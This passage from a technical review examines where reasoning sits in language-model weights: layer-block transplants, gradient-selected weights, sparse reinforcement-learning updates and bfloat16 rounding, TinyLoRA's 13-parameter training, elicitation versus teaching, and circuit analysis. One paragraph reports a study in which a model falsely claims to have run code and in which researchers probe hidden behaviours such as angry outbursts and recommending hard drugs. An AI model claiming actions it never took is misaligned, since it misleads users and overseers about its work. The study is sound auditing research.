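| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 74.3% → 78.2% | 14.2% → 19.4% | 13.3% → 17.2% |
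| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 86.2% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 47.5% | 31.4% → 35.6% |

The mean gains were 3.2 points on the 87 problems (95% interval 0.8 to 5.6), 4.2 on AIME 2024 (1.8 to 6.6) and 5.1 on AIME 2025 (1.2 to 9.1). All three intervals exclude zero, but they account only for the variation between rounds of answers to the same problems. Llama 8B and Ministral 14B did slightly worse on AIME 2024.

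Lee and colleagues had used the 87 problems to choose the blocks, so they also tested the models on the remaining 413 problems of MATH500. Five models improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and Ministral 14B lost 1.0 point. For the two Qwen models and Llama, whose reasoning versions score far higher on these problems, the block closed only a tenth to a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap must come from other layers or from how layers interact.

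### Blocks at other positions

The study's best feature is its controls. In each model, Lee and colleagues also copied weights from blocks of the same width as the chosen one, shifting the position two layers at a time. The chosen block outscored the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, though the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 8. Blocks that did not overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. With those blocks, the receiving model still solved 82.2% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 91.9% for the chosen blocks.

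The layers that changed most were not the best ones to copy. Across layers, the median rank correlation between displacement and the size of the weight change was close to zero (−0.014). When Lee and colleagues placed the block where the weights had changed most, it did worse than the chosen block in all 18 comparisons, by 7.1 points on average. In Ministral 3B, this alternative block was the first nine layers, and copying them cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 13.6%.

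Choosing a block by displacement has weaknesses too. The choice depends on which model the reasoning model is compared with. Using the instruction-tuned version instead of the base model selected a completely different block in all three Ministral models. Blocks close to those alternatives scored lower in all nine comparisons, so the original choice was better. The choice also depends on the cutoff. In Llama, a cutoff of 60% would select 28 of the 32 layers, and one of 90% would select only five. When the inputs were AIME 2025 problems, the selected block beat the average of three random blocks in only one of six models, even when tested on AIME 2025.

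In a seventh model, OLMo 3 7B, the position of the copied layers mattered less. Lee and colleagues copied layers 8 to 14 from its fully fine-tuned reasoning version into its base model, which gained 8.0 points on the 87 problems. Copying blocks that started at layers 12, 14 and 22 raised accuracy more, by up to 11.5 points, and 10 of the 13 positions they tried gave some improvement. Copying layers 24 to 30 lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Because the layers were copied into a base model, part of the gains may come from presenting answers better.

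OLMo's developers also published copies of the model from different stages of its reasoning training. The displacement pattern in layers 8 to 14 was nearly complete after 12,000 training steps and changed little afterwards, but accuracy on the two AIME tests rose by another 18 and 13 points.

The copied blocks also made answers longer on average, so Lee and colleagues checked whether length alone could explain the gains. They made five of the original models continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever an answer ended early. On AIME, this helped less than the copied block in Qwen 14B and all three Ministral models. On the 87 easier problems, forcing moderately longer answers worked slightly better than the block in two Ministral models. Length may account for some of the gain on the easier problems, but it probably doesn't account for most of the gain on AIME.

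The Ministral models even improved on AIME problems that their reasoning versions had failed. This could mean that a copied block does something new in a different model, but the prompt may also have lowered the reasoning versions' scores. When the researchers collected those versions' solutions, they used their own instruction in place of the standard one, which tells Ministral's reasoning models to write out a draft of their thinking.

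A successful copy also does not show that the donor depends on the copied layers. Lee and colleagues tested this with a medical model derived from Llama 8B. Copying layers 13 to 18 of the medical model into the instruction-tuned Llama raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. They then gave the medical model Llama's version of those layers, and its accuracy went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Of the five claims about a set of weights, the copy supports the claim that they are enough when transplanted, and the reverse exchange counts against the claim that the trained model needs them. The same reverse exchange on the reasoning models would test whether they need their own blocks.

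### Weights with small gradients

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights across a reasoning model by gradient, which measures how quickly the loss responds to a change in a weight. They then copied the training changes for only the lowest-ranked or highest-ranked 10%, 5% or 1% of weights into a base model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.2% on GSM8K with the lowest-ranked 10% and 70.8% with a smaller share. With the highest-ranked weights, the model collapsed. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is mainly located in weights with small gradients.

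The result has a simpler explanation. For small changes,

change in loss ≈ sum of (gradient × change in weight)

so altering weights whose gradients are near zero does little damage. Altering the most sensitive weights while leaving the rest at their old values can easily break the model. The experiment may therefore show which weights are safe to change, without showing which ones do the reasoning. GSM8K is a poor test for telling the two apart, because Qwen2.5-7B models already solve most of its problems.

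The contribution of the low-gradient weights is clearer on harder tests. Yang and colleagues combined a safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek reasoning model. They took 5% of the weights from each, choosing those with the highest gradients for safety and the lowest for reasoning. The combined model solved 10 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 4 for the safety model and 18 for the reasoning model. The low-gradient weights therefore seem to account for some of the gain on AIME, but less than half. On MATH500 the combined model scored 69.4%, below even the safety model's 74.0%.

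When Yang and colleagues left out the low-gradient selection, GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.15%. They take this to confirm that reasoning relies on low-gradient weights. But the safety model scored 69.4% on its own, so combining the models destroyed an ability it already had. This again points to interference between the two models.

### Layers that matter and layers that change

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, rated layers with a related measure. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the weight, so they defined

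importance of a layer = sum over its weights of | gradient × weight |

In a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the early and late layers mattered most on mathematics problems, while the middle layers mattered most on text from books.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own correct solutions, which they call self-improvement, and the weights changed most in the middle layers. Across the models they tested, self-improvement raised scores on problems like those in the training data but lowered them on other reasoning tests. They also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen's specialised mathematics model of the same size, which reasons better in general, and found that the early and late layers differed most. Yuan and colleagues infer that self-improvement mostly alters layers that matter little for reasoning, and that the model memorises its training data as a result.

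This reading is plausible, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it. The mathematics model was trained on about 700 billion tokens of real data, while the self-improved one learned from a limited set of its own answers. The amount of data, its source and its variety could each affect which layers change and how well the model generalises. The comparison also did not include a self-improvement run with the middle layers frozen, which would test whether the harm disappears. The results of Lee and colleagues are another reason not to judge layers by how far their weights moved.

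A layer can be too important to exchange, which may explain why the importance scores seem to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that useful blocks were often in the middle of a model. The first and last layers have to work with the model's own embeddings and output head, and replacing them can damage everything in between. In OLMo, exchanging blocks at either end lowered accuracy. Shao and Wu found that disabling matrices in the early or late layers of Qwen2.5-32B always produced nonsense, even in ordinary conversation. Middle blocks may transfer well partly because exchanging them does less damage to the receiving model.

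The gradient measure of Yang and colleagues is also consistent with the importance scores. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 has an importance of 0.02, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.5 has an importance of 0.005. The first weight ranks lower by gradient but higher by importance, and both methods could select it as relevant to reasoning.

### Three exchanges from one reasoning model

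Three of the teams used DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model as a donor, which makes their choices easier to compare:

| Team | Weights copied | Approximate number | Receiving model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and Wu | Output projections in all 28 layers | 0.36 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Longer answers, no notable gain on hard problems |
| Lee and colleagues | Everything in layers 12–18 | 1.6 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 from 11.9% to 17.5% |
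| Yang and colleagues | Lowest-gradient 10% of weights | 0.76 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K at 83.2% |

The sets of weights overlap. Layers 12 to 18 include a quarter of the output projections, and the low-gradient weights could be in any layer. The results are compatible but can't be ranked, because the number of weights, the receiving model and the test all differ. Lee and colleagues chose an instruction-tuned receiver because, unlike a base model, it already follows the prompt and formats its answers properly.

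The third receiver raises a further problem because DeepSeek made the donor from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the donor's difference from the general Qwen2.5-7B includes a large amount of mathematical pretraining as well as the reasoning training. He and Cao found no regular scaling between the general and mathematical versions, whose singular values differ by about a third. Weights that change by that much are more likely to be incompatible with the receiver's other weights, which may be one reason why the high-gradient weights caused a collapse.

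Findings about weight change also depend on whether researchers examine layers or types of matrix. He and Cao found that the output projections grew by almost the same proportion in every layer, so this growth stands out in a comparison of types of matrix but not of layers. Lee and colleagues copied whole layers, so they could not tell which matrices produced the gain.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by copying different sets of weights separately into the instruction-tuned model and testing each version on the same problems. The sets would be the output projections of layers 12 to 18, the feed-forward blocks of those layers, and the same numbers of weights from other layers. If the output projections of those seven layers produced the gain, both the type of matrix and its position would matter. If only complete layers produced it, the fit between the matrices within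 a layer would matter more than any one type.

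## How small a weight change is enough, and how that depends on model size

Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged. Morris and colleagues got most of the gain from reinforcement learning on school problems by training only 13 numbers. Larger models generally need fewer trained numbers and fewer worked examples. This suggests the training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, although much of the evidence comes from Qwen models and mathematics tests that may resemble their training data. A small update is also not evidence that reasoning depends on a small group of weights, because 13 trained numbers can change billions of weights at once.

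### Counting the weights that change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 4% and 32% of the weights had changed, depending on the model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights.

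The changed weights are spread across nearly every matrix of every layer, in similar proportions. Only the normalisation weights hardly change. A count of changed weights therefore does not single out the output projections, although Shao and Wu's hypothesis might suggest that it would.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. One run used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500, against 69.8% for the original run. The difference could be due to chance, but the restriction did not lower the score.

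The paper goes further and calls the two resulting models nearly identical, since 90.5% of their weights agree to within 0.00001. Most of that agreement is automatic, because it comes from weights that the restricted run held fixed. If those were about 77% of the weights, the share that had not changed in the published PRIME model, then about two fifths of the weights that could move ended up differing by more than 0.00001. All the weights agree to within 0.0001, but many of them may never have moved that far from their starting values.

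The experiment shows that training this subset alone is enough, but it doesn't establish that the choice of subset matters, because it has no comparison with random weights. Adewuyi and colleagues matched the performance of full training by training random sets of only 1% of a model's weights.

A model apparently needs little adjustment to learn from text it could have written itself, so reinforcement learning itself is probably not the reason so few weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct solutions, about 91% of its weights stayed the same. Training on preferences between answers unlike the model's own left only 7% or 8% unchanged.

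### Rounding in 16-bit storage

Part of the effect comes from the way computers store weights. Most developers use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, and anything in between gets rounded. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a rule of thumb:

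smallest visible change ≈ | weight | / 256

A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the AdamW optimizer moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 per step, so this takes about 26 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 has to move by only 0.000002, which can happen in a single step.

Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small changes add up, and rounds it to 16 bits each time the model runs. Miahi and Belilovsky followed five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters through 400 steps. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of weights that changed per step quickly fell below 1% and stayed there.

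Rounding also complicates the count. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.0005, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only 0.000004 apart, so a weight could move by two of these steps and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance proportional to the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored bits are the same:

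| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Supervised, on DeepSeek's solutions | 2.8% |
| The resulting 1.5B reasoning model | Reinforcement learning, five versions | 36–54% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, two versions | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |
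| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% |

Across all the models tested, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The fairest comparison is between the two 14-billion-parameter models, which started from the same base and were both trained on mathematics. By the better count, reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it changed up to 64% of the weights in a model, so "a small subnetwork" is a poor description.

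Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite research in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity but did not improve performance. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to update nearly all the weights, with rounding hiding most of the changes.

The visible changes are still not randomly located. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using different data and methods. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in either. In the query matrix of one layer, this ratio averaged 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. For the output projection, it averaged 0.55, against 0.37 expected by chance.

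They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained model, which they say concentrates the changes in particular rows and columns. When they rotated some of its matrices without changing the model's function, the overlap disappeared. But rounding could produce some of the same pattern. All five runs started from the same weights, so the same small weights would be the first to show a change, and rotating a matrix moves its small weights to other positions. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the only cause, because the training software they examined accumulates gradients in 32 bits.

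### A simpler optimizer changes far fewer weights

The number of changed weights also depends on the optimizer. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so two weights with gradients of 1 and 0.001 move by similar amounts. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler method, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the first weight moves a thousand times further than the second. Most of SGD's changes are then so small that rounding removes them.

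Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using either AdamW or SGD. In Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD changed about 0.01%, or somewhat under a million weights. The AdamW version averaged 69.5% on six tests and the SGD version averaged 70.0%. In Qwen3-1.7B, AdamW changed 8.9% of the weights and SGD changed 0.06%, and the two versions averaged 58.2% and 56.8% respectively. The models were already capable before this training, and these scores compare only the two optimizers, so they do not show how much Qwen3-8B gained from the change to under a million weights.

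Even so, reasoning training can't require a particular number of changed weights if one setting alters that number several hundredfold with little effect on the scores. The result is also hard to reconcile with *ReasonAny*'s conclusion that reasoning is mainly located in weights with small gradients, because SGD makes visible changes only where the gradient is large relative to the weight, and the models trained with it did about as well.

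### How TinyLoRA works

Morris and colleagues developed TinyLoRA, a method that adjusts only a few numbers during training but lets them affect most of the model. It builds on two earlier methods.

The first is the ordinary low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W after training = W + AB

The rank r is the width of the narrow side. At rank 1, a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix needs 7,168 trained numbers, and all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-7B together need about 2.5 million.

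The second method, LoRA-XS, starts from the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and keeps only the r directions that W stretches most. It then trains a small grid R, with r rows and r columns, that mixes these directions:

W after training = W + UΣRVᵀ

At rank r = 1, LoRA-XS trains one number per weight matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so LoRA-XS must train at least 196 numbers.

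TinyLoRA replaces the trained grid with a sum of fixed random grids P₁, P₂ and so on, and trains only the factor v in front of each:

W after training = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Several matrices can share the same factors. If each trained number serves up to 16 matrices, 13 numbers are enough for all 196.

Suppose r is 2, the paper's usual choice, and there is one random grid, with rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.3). If training sets v to 0.1, the grid R has rows (0.05, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.03). The adapted matrix takes the part of its input that lies along its two strongest input directions, mixes it in these proportions, and adds the result along its two strongest output directions. Because v only scales the whole adjustment, training can change the adjustment's strength and sign but not its pattern.

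That pattern covers nearly every entry of the matrix. The 196 matrices contain 6.5 billion weights, or 86% of the model. Each of the 13 trained numbers scales a fixed adjustment up or down across a whole group of these matrices, so the 13 numbers are not 13 individual reasoning weights.

The patterns combine directions from the pretrained weights at random, so they were not chosen for their relevance to reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning normally avoids the strongest directions of a weight matrix, and that training only the weights most closely tied to those directions gave the worst results among the subsets they compared. TinyLoRA changes the model along just these directions and still works. Evidently, a change can help even along directions that unrestricted training normally avoids.

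### Scores with 13 trained numbers

In Morris and colleagues' first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K before training. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning added about 4 points, while training 13 raised the score to 91% and training 120 raised it to 95%. Using the same adapters, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

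Morris and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of information in the training signal. A reward for a right or wrong answer contains at most one bit, so four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. A written solution contains far more, but much of it concerns wording, and supervised training does not mark which parts matter. A tiny adapter therefore has to use its limited capacity to fit the wording as well as the parts that matter.

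This is a reasonable explanation, but the two kinds of training also differ in who wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, while the supervised runs used answers supplied to it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs may behave differently. Mukherjee and colleagues tried such training and found that 91% of the weights stayed the same, which suggests that it would.

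The second experiment used harder training problems and six tests. The last column gives the share of the improvement from full training that each adapter recovered:

| Model | Trained numbers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 55.0% | 2.1% | 32.7% | |
| | 63 | 64.1% | 7.3% | 39.9% | 47% |
| | 252 | 66.4% | 13.3% | 45.0% | 80% |
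| | 504 | 66.6% | 16.7% | 46.1% | 88% |
| | all | 69.0% | 15.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% | |
| | 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% | 66% |
| | 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% | 87% |
| | 392 | 77.0% | 16.7% | 54.4% | 95% |
| | all | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 63.6% | 13.3% | 37.2% | |
| | 196 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 43.7% | 29% |
| | 392 | 74.8% | 26.7% | 52.8% | 70% |
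| | all | 80.2% | 40.0% | 59.5% | 100% |

Training 13 parameters also helped on problems harder than those in GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from solving about one AIME problem in 30 to about five, and training all its weights raised that only to about six.

The baselines are a weakness because they vary between measurements for both models. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 76.0% in Morris and colleagues' results, but *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) measured 84.6% on 500 of the test problems. Training 63 parameters brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 85.3%, and full training brought it to 87.0%. The gain from training 63 parameters is therefore less than one percentage point when measured from the higher baseline.

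The paper with the higher baseline lowers that baseline by 1.5 points to allow for sensitivity to the prompt's format, and a sample of 500 problems has a margin of error of about 3 points. These uncertainties do not explain the whole gap between the baselines. Some of the improvement on GSM8K therefore probably comes from better use of the expected format, a change that training a few parameters could plausibly produce.

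### Smaller updates in larger models

Morris and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to reach 95% of their peak performance on GSM8K. The smallest updates improved only the larger models. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks by changing only a handful of parameters.

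A target defined as a share of peak performance favours larger models, because they start closer to their peak. In the second experiment, the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model scores 91.7% on GSM8K. Ninety-five per cent of that is 87.1%, which the untrained model already exceeds, so it would need no trained parameters to meet a 95% target.

The larger model also does better when measured by the share of the full gain recovered, which is a fairer comparison. The 3-billion-parameter model has more layers, so it has 252 adapted matrices, compared with 196 in the 7-billion-parameter model. With one trained number per matrix, the smaller model recovered 80% of the full gain and the larger one 87%. With two per matrix, they recovered 88% and 95%. The larger model's advantage is modest, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

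Factors other than size also affect how small a change is enough. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the same shape as the general 7-billion-parameter model and more mathematical pretraining, but training one number per matrix recovered only 29% of the gain from full training. It had not been through the general model's instruction tuning, and it had more to gain from full training. A tiny update may therefore work best on a model that has already had much of its post-training.

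*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports similarly small numbers for a wider range of tasks. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across model sizes and families, the recovered share followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, so there is no sharp threshold in that number either.

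The share of weights that visibly change is less clearly related to size. In the Tülu models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, preference training changed 18.6% of the weights at 8 billion parameters and 4.8% at 70 billion. That is about 1.5 billion weights in the smaller model and 3.4 billion in the larger one. The smaller percentage could also result from a lower learning rate for the larger model.

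In Zhu and colleagues' results, the share of unchanged weights does not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was about 80% in the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and 68% in the one with 14 billion. The share was highest, at 92%, in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Experts that process fewer tokens have fewer chances to change, so this may reflect the architecture more than the parameter count. Miahi and Belilovsky found that the share of weights left unchanged per step was almost the same at every size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

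### Twenty-nine worked solutions

A small amount of data can also be enough, but in one experiment this worked only for a large model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered a substantial part of the gain from reasoning training. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved slightly or got worse, although their loss on held-out traces fell.

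A larger model also has more weights to adjust, so the researchers repeated the training on the 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter, which trains about 10 million parameters, or 0.03% of the model's total. The model still improved substantially. The adapter has far fewer parameters than the 1.5 billion in the smallest model, so the larger model's advantage must come from what it had learned before the 29 traces.

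This apparent threshold between 7 and 32 billion parameters applies to one kind of training, in which a model imitates a much stronger model's long solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model that gained little from 29 such traces is the same one that Morris and colleagues improved by training 13 parameters on its own attempts. Imitation seems harder for a small model than improving its own solutions.

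More traces would probably help the smaller models. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two small models on increasing amounts of reasoning about competitive programming. Scores fell at first, then rose faster than log-linearly with the amount of data. If mathematics follows the same pattern, 29 traces may have been enough to lower the small Qwen models' scores but too few to raise them again. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model shows that distillation can work at that size with enough data.

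Small models can also improve through reinforcement learning with adapters. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for less than a day on a single GPU. Success depended on both the adapter's capacity and the starting model, so a threshold measured with one combination may not hold for others.

### Existing ability or new learning

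Researchers call training elicitation when it brings out an ability the weights already support, and teaching when it adds a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model can get the same test score before training whether the ability is hidden or missing, so that score can't be used to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

The paper proposes to measure how much a model learns from its data, in bits:

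excess description length = bits needed to predict each answer before training on it − bits needed to predict the same answers with the final model

An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit. Suppose two models each train on four answers, and each model's probability for the answers rises from 1/8 to 1/2. After training, the four answers take 4 bits in total. The first model reaches 1/2 after one example, so its answers take 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 bits during training, an excess of 2 over the final total. The second stays at 1/8 for three examples and gives the fourth a probability of 1/4, so its answers take 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11 bits, an excess of 7. The first pattern suggests elicitation, and the second suggests teaching.

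*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

By this standard, TinyLoRA's result on GSM8K is mostly elicitation. Its thirteen trained numbers, at 16 bits each, occupy 26 bytes, which is enough for about 26 letters but not for the text of one GSM8K problem. The fixed directions contain no information about the training problems either, so the knowledge the model needs about dozens, fractions and the order of operations must have been in its weights before training.

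Morris and colleagues suggest that training may only change the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Their larger adapters produced longer answers along with higher rewards. Writing more steps improves how a model solves problems, as Cobbe and colleagues' experiments showed, but it requires no new mathematical knowledge.

Some of the reasoning gain may not need any weight change. *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes a method that guides a base model through structured steps without training it. In several domains, the guided model matched or outperformed models with post-trained thinking modes. The method worked less well on tasks that involve risk or uncertainty, and its effect depended on model size, so it did not replace training everywhere.

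A related experiment supports using small updates to test what a model already contains. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained adapters in which only a random fraction of the parameters could change. They took Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it had not run, and fine-tuned it on open examples of this behaviour. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, the model reached 64% of the level it reached with all of them. Two behaviours that a large search had never found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, reached 0%. When all the parameters could change, the difference disappeared.

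Kane and colleagues studied habits, which a model may be able to produce but rarely does, not problem-solving ability. Still, their design shows that the TinyLoRA experiments lack a comparison task that the model certainly could not do before training. If training 13 numbers failed on such a task but succeeded on GSM8K, the case for elicitation would be stronger.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities a model already has. Training 13 parameters recovered two thirds of the gain from full training on the six harder tests, and the remaining third could include new learning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even an adapter with 100,352 trained parameters recovered only 80% of the gain. Results from a small adapter show how much of an improvement needs little information, but longer training on harder problems may depend on the part that needs more.

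### Qwen, Llama and possible contamination

The tiny updates worked much better in Qwen models than in Llama models. Llama generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and it barely improved with fewer than five. Among models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K with 100 trained parameters and Llama averaged 60%, though the two families may have started from different scores.

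Alibaba included large amounts of mathematics in Qwen2.5's pretraining, which could have given the models an ability that Llama has to a lesser degree. But the data may also have included test questions or close copies of them, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has memorised solutions, a small update may be enough to make it use them, and the result will look just like elicited reasoning.

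Contamination could also contribute to the effect of size, even on the harder tests, because the AIME 2024 problems were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and MATH500 is older. A better test would be to train the same small adapters in both families, at several sizes, on newly generated problems with invented words, such as those in PrOntoQA.

*LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, an article in the language-model newsletter *The Kaitchup*, makes a simpler criticism. It calls the experiments "interesting but incomplete" and describes them as further confirmation that reinforcement learning on Qwen reliably helps with mathematics. That is a fair comment on the choice of model, but it does not explain why so few parameters are enough, which is the new part of the result.

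### Attempts to repeat the results

No independent group seems to have published a full repeat of the 13-number experiment, although programmers have released code for trying one. There is better support for a weaker claim, reported by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, that rank-1 adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning. Hugging Face reports in its *TRL documentation* that its software reproduces their results with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The smallest such adapter for a Llama model of this size has about 3 million trained numbers, more than 200,000 times as many as TinyLoRA's 13. Hugging Face's results therefore confirm that reinforcement learning can work through a small adapter outside the Qwen family, but not that it can work through one as small as TinyLoRA's.

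In an informal analysis, *is reasoning low rank*, the blogger hav4ik compressed a weight change after ordinary training. The analysis used DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other developers had trained from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Hav4ik subtracted the old weights from the new ones, kept only the 64 strongest directions of each difference, and added these to the old model. With the most common of 32 answers counted for each problem, the old model solved 54.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, DeepScaleR 59.0% and the compressed version 61.3%.

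This is compatible with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes matrices in nearly all possible directions, with an average rank above 99% of the maximum, because rank counts every direction equally, however small the change along it. A difference with singular values of 10, 5, 0.01 and 0.01 has full rank, although the first two directions contain almost all of it. Rounding can add tiny changes in many directions, because it scatters small irregular changes over the matrix. In DeepScaleR, Zhu and colleagues found that 46% of the weights had changed, yet a much simpler adjustment was enough to keep the gain on AIME.

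## Attention heads, neurons and layers in small and large models

Researchers also look for the parts of a model responsible for reasoning by disabling parts and recording which answers fail. They have found attention heads, layers and individual weights that models need for mathematics, but disabling them often impairs other abilities too. Other experiments suggest that base models already have many of the abilities that reasoning models use, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use those abilities. On very simple tasks, small and large models rely on the same kinds of attention heads. None of the studies below tracks how a component changes as models grow past a size at which reasoning appears.

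### How to find a circuit

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the smallest circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that reproduces a model's behaviour on one task. The search starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". In the second, corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the model should write "John". They measured the behaviour as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

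Suppose that this gap is 4 on the original prompt. A researcher reruns that prompt, replacing one head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. Replacing head A's output lowers the gap to 1, replacing head B's lowers it to 3.9, and replacing head C's lowers it to 2.5, so the researcher keeps A and C and drops B. The researcher then tests A and C together by giving every other component its corrupted output. Tigges and colleagues required a circuit to keep at least 80% of the model's performance, so here the gap would have to stay at 3.2 or above. If it fell to 1, the search would have missed at least one important component.

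In some models, "name-mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Other heads lower the score of the name that has already appeared twice.

A large model has too many connections to test one at a time, so researchers usually estimate the effects:

importance of a connection ≈ (original activity − corrupted activity) × average gradient

The method averages the gradient over several points between the two activities, because the gradient at a single point can give a wrong estimate. If the output is z² and z changes from 3 to 0, the output falls by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, which would predict a fall of 18, but the average gradient between 3 and 0 is 3, which correctly predicts a fall of 9. For a real model, the result is still only an estimate, so the circuit has to pass the final test.

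### Heads that appear after reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with versions trained further for reasoning. They built the circuits from AIME 2024 problems and counted the attention heads that appeared in them only after the further training. The starting model's circuit contained 56 of its 336 heads.

| Further training | New heads | Mostly found in |
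|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distillation from R1 | 32 | early to middle layers |
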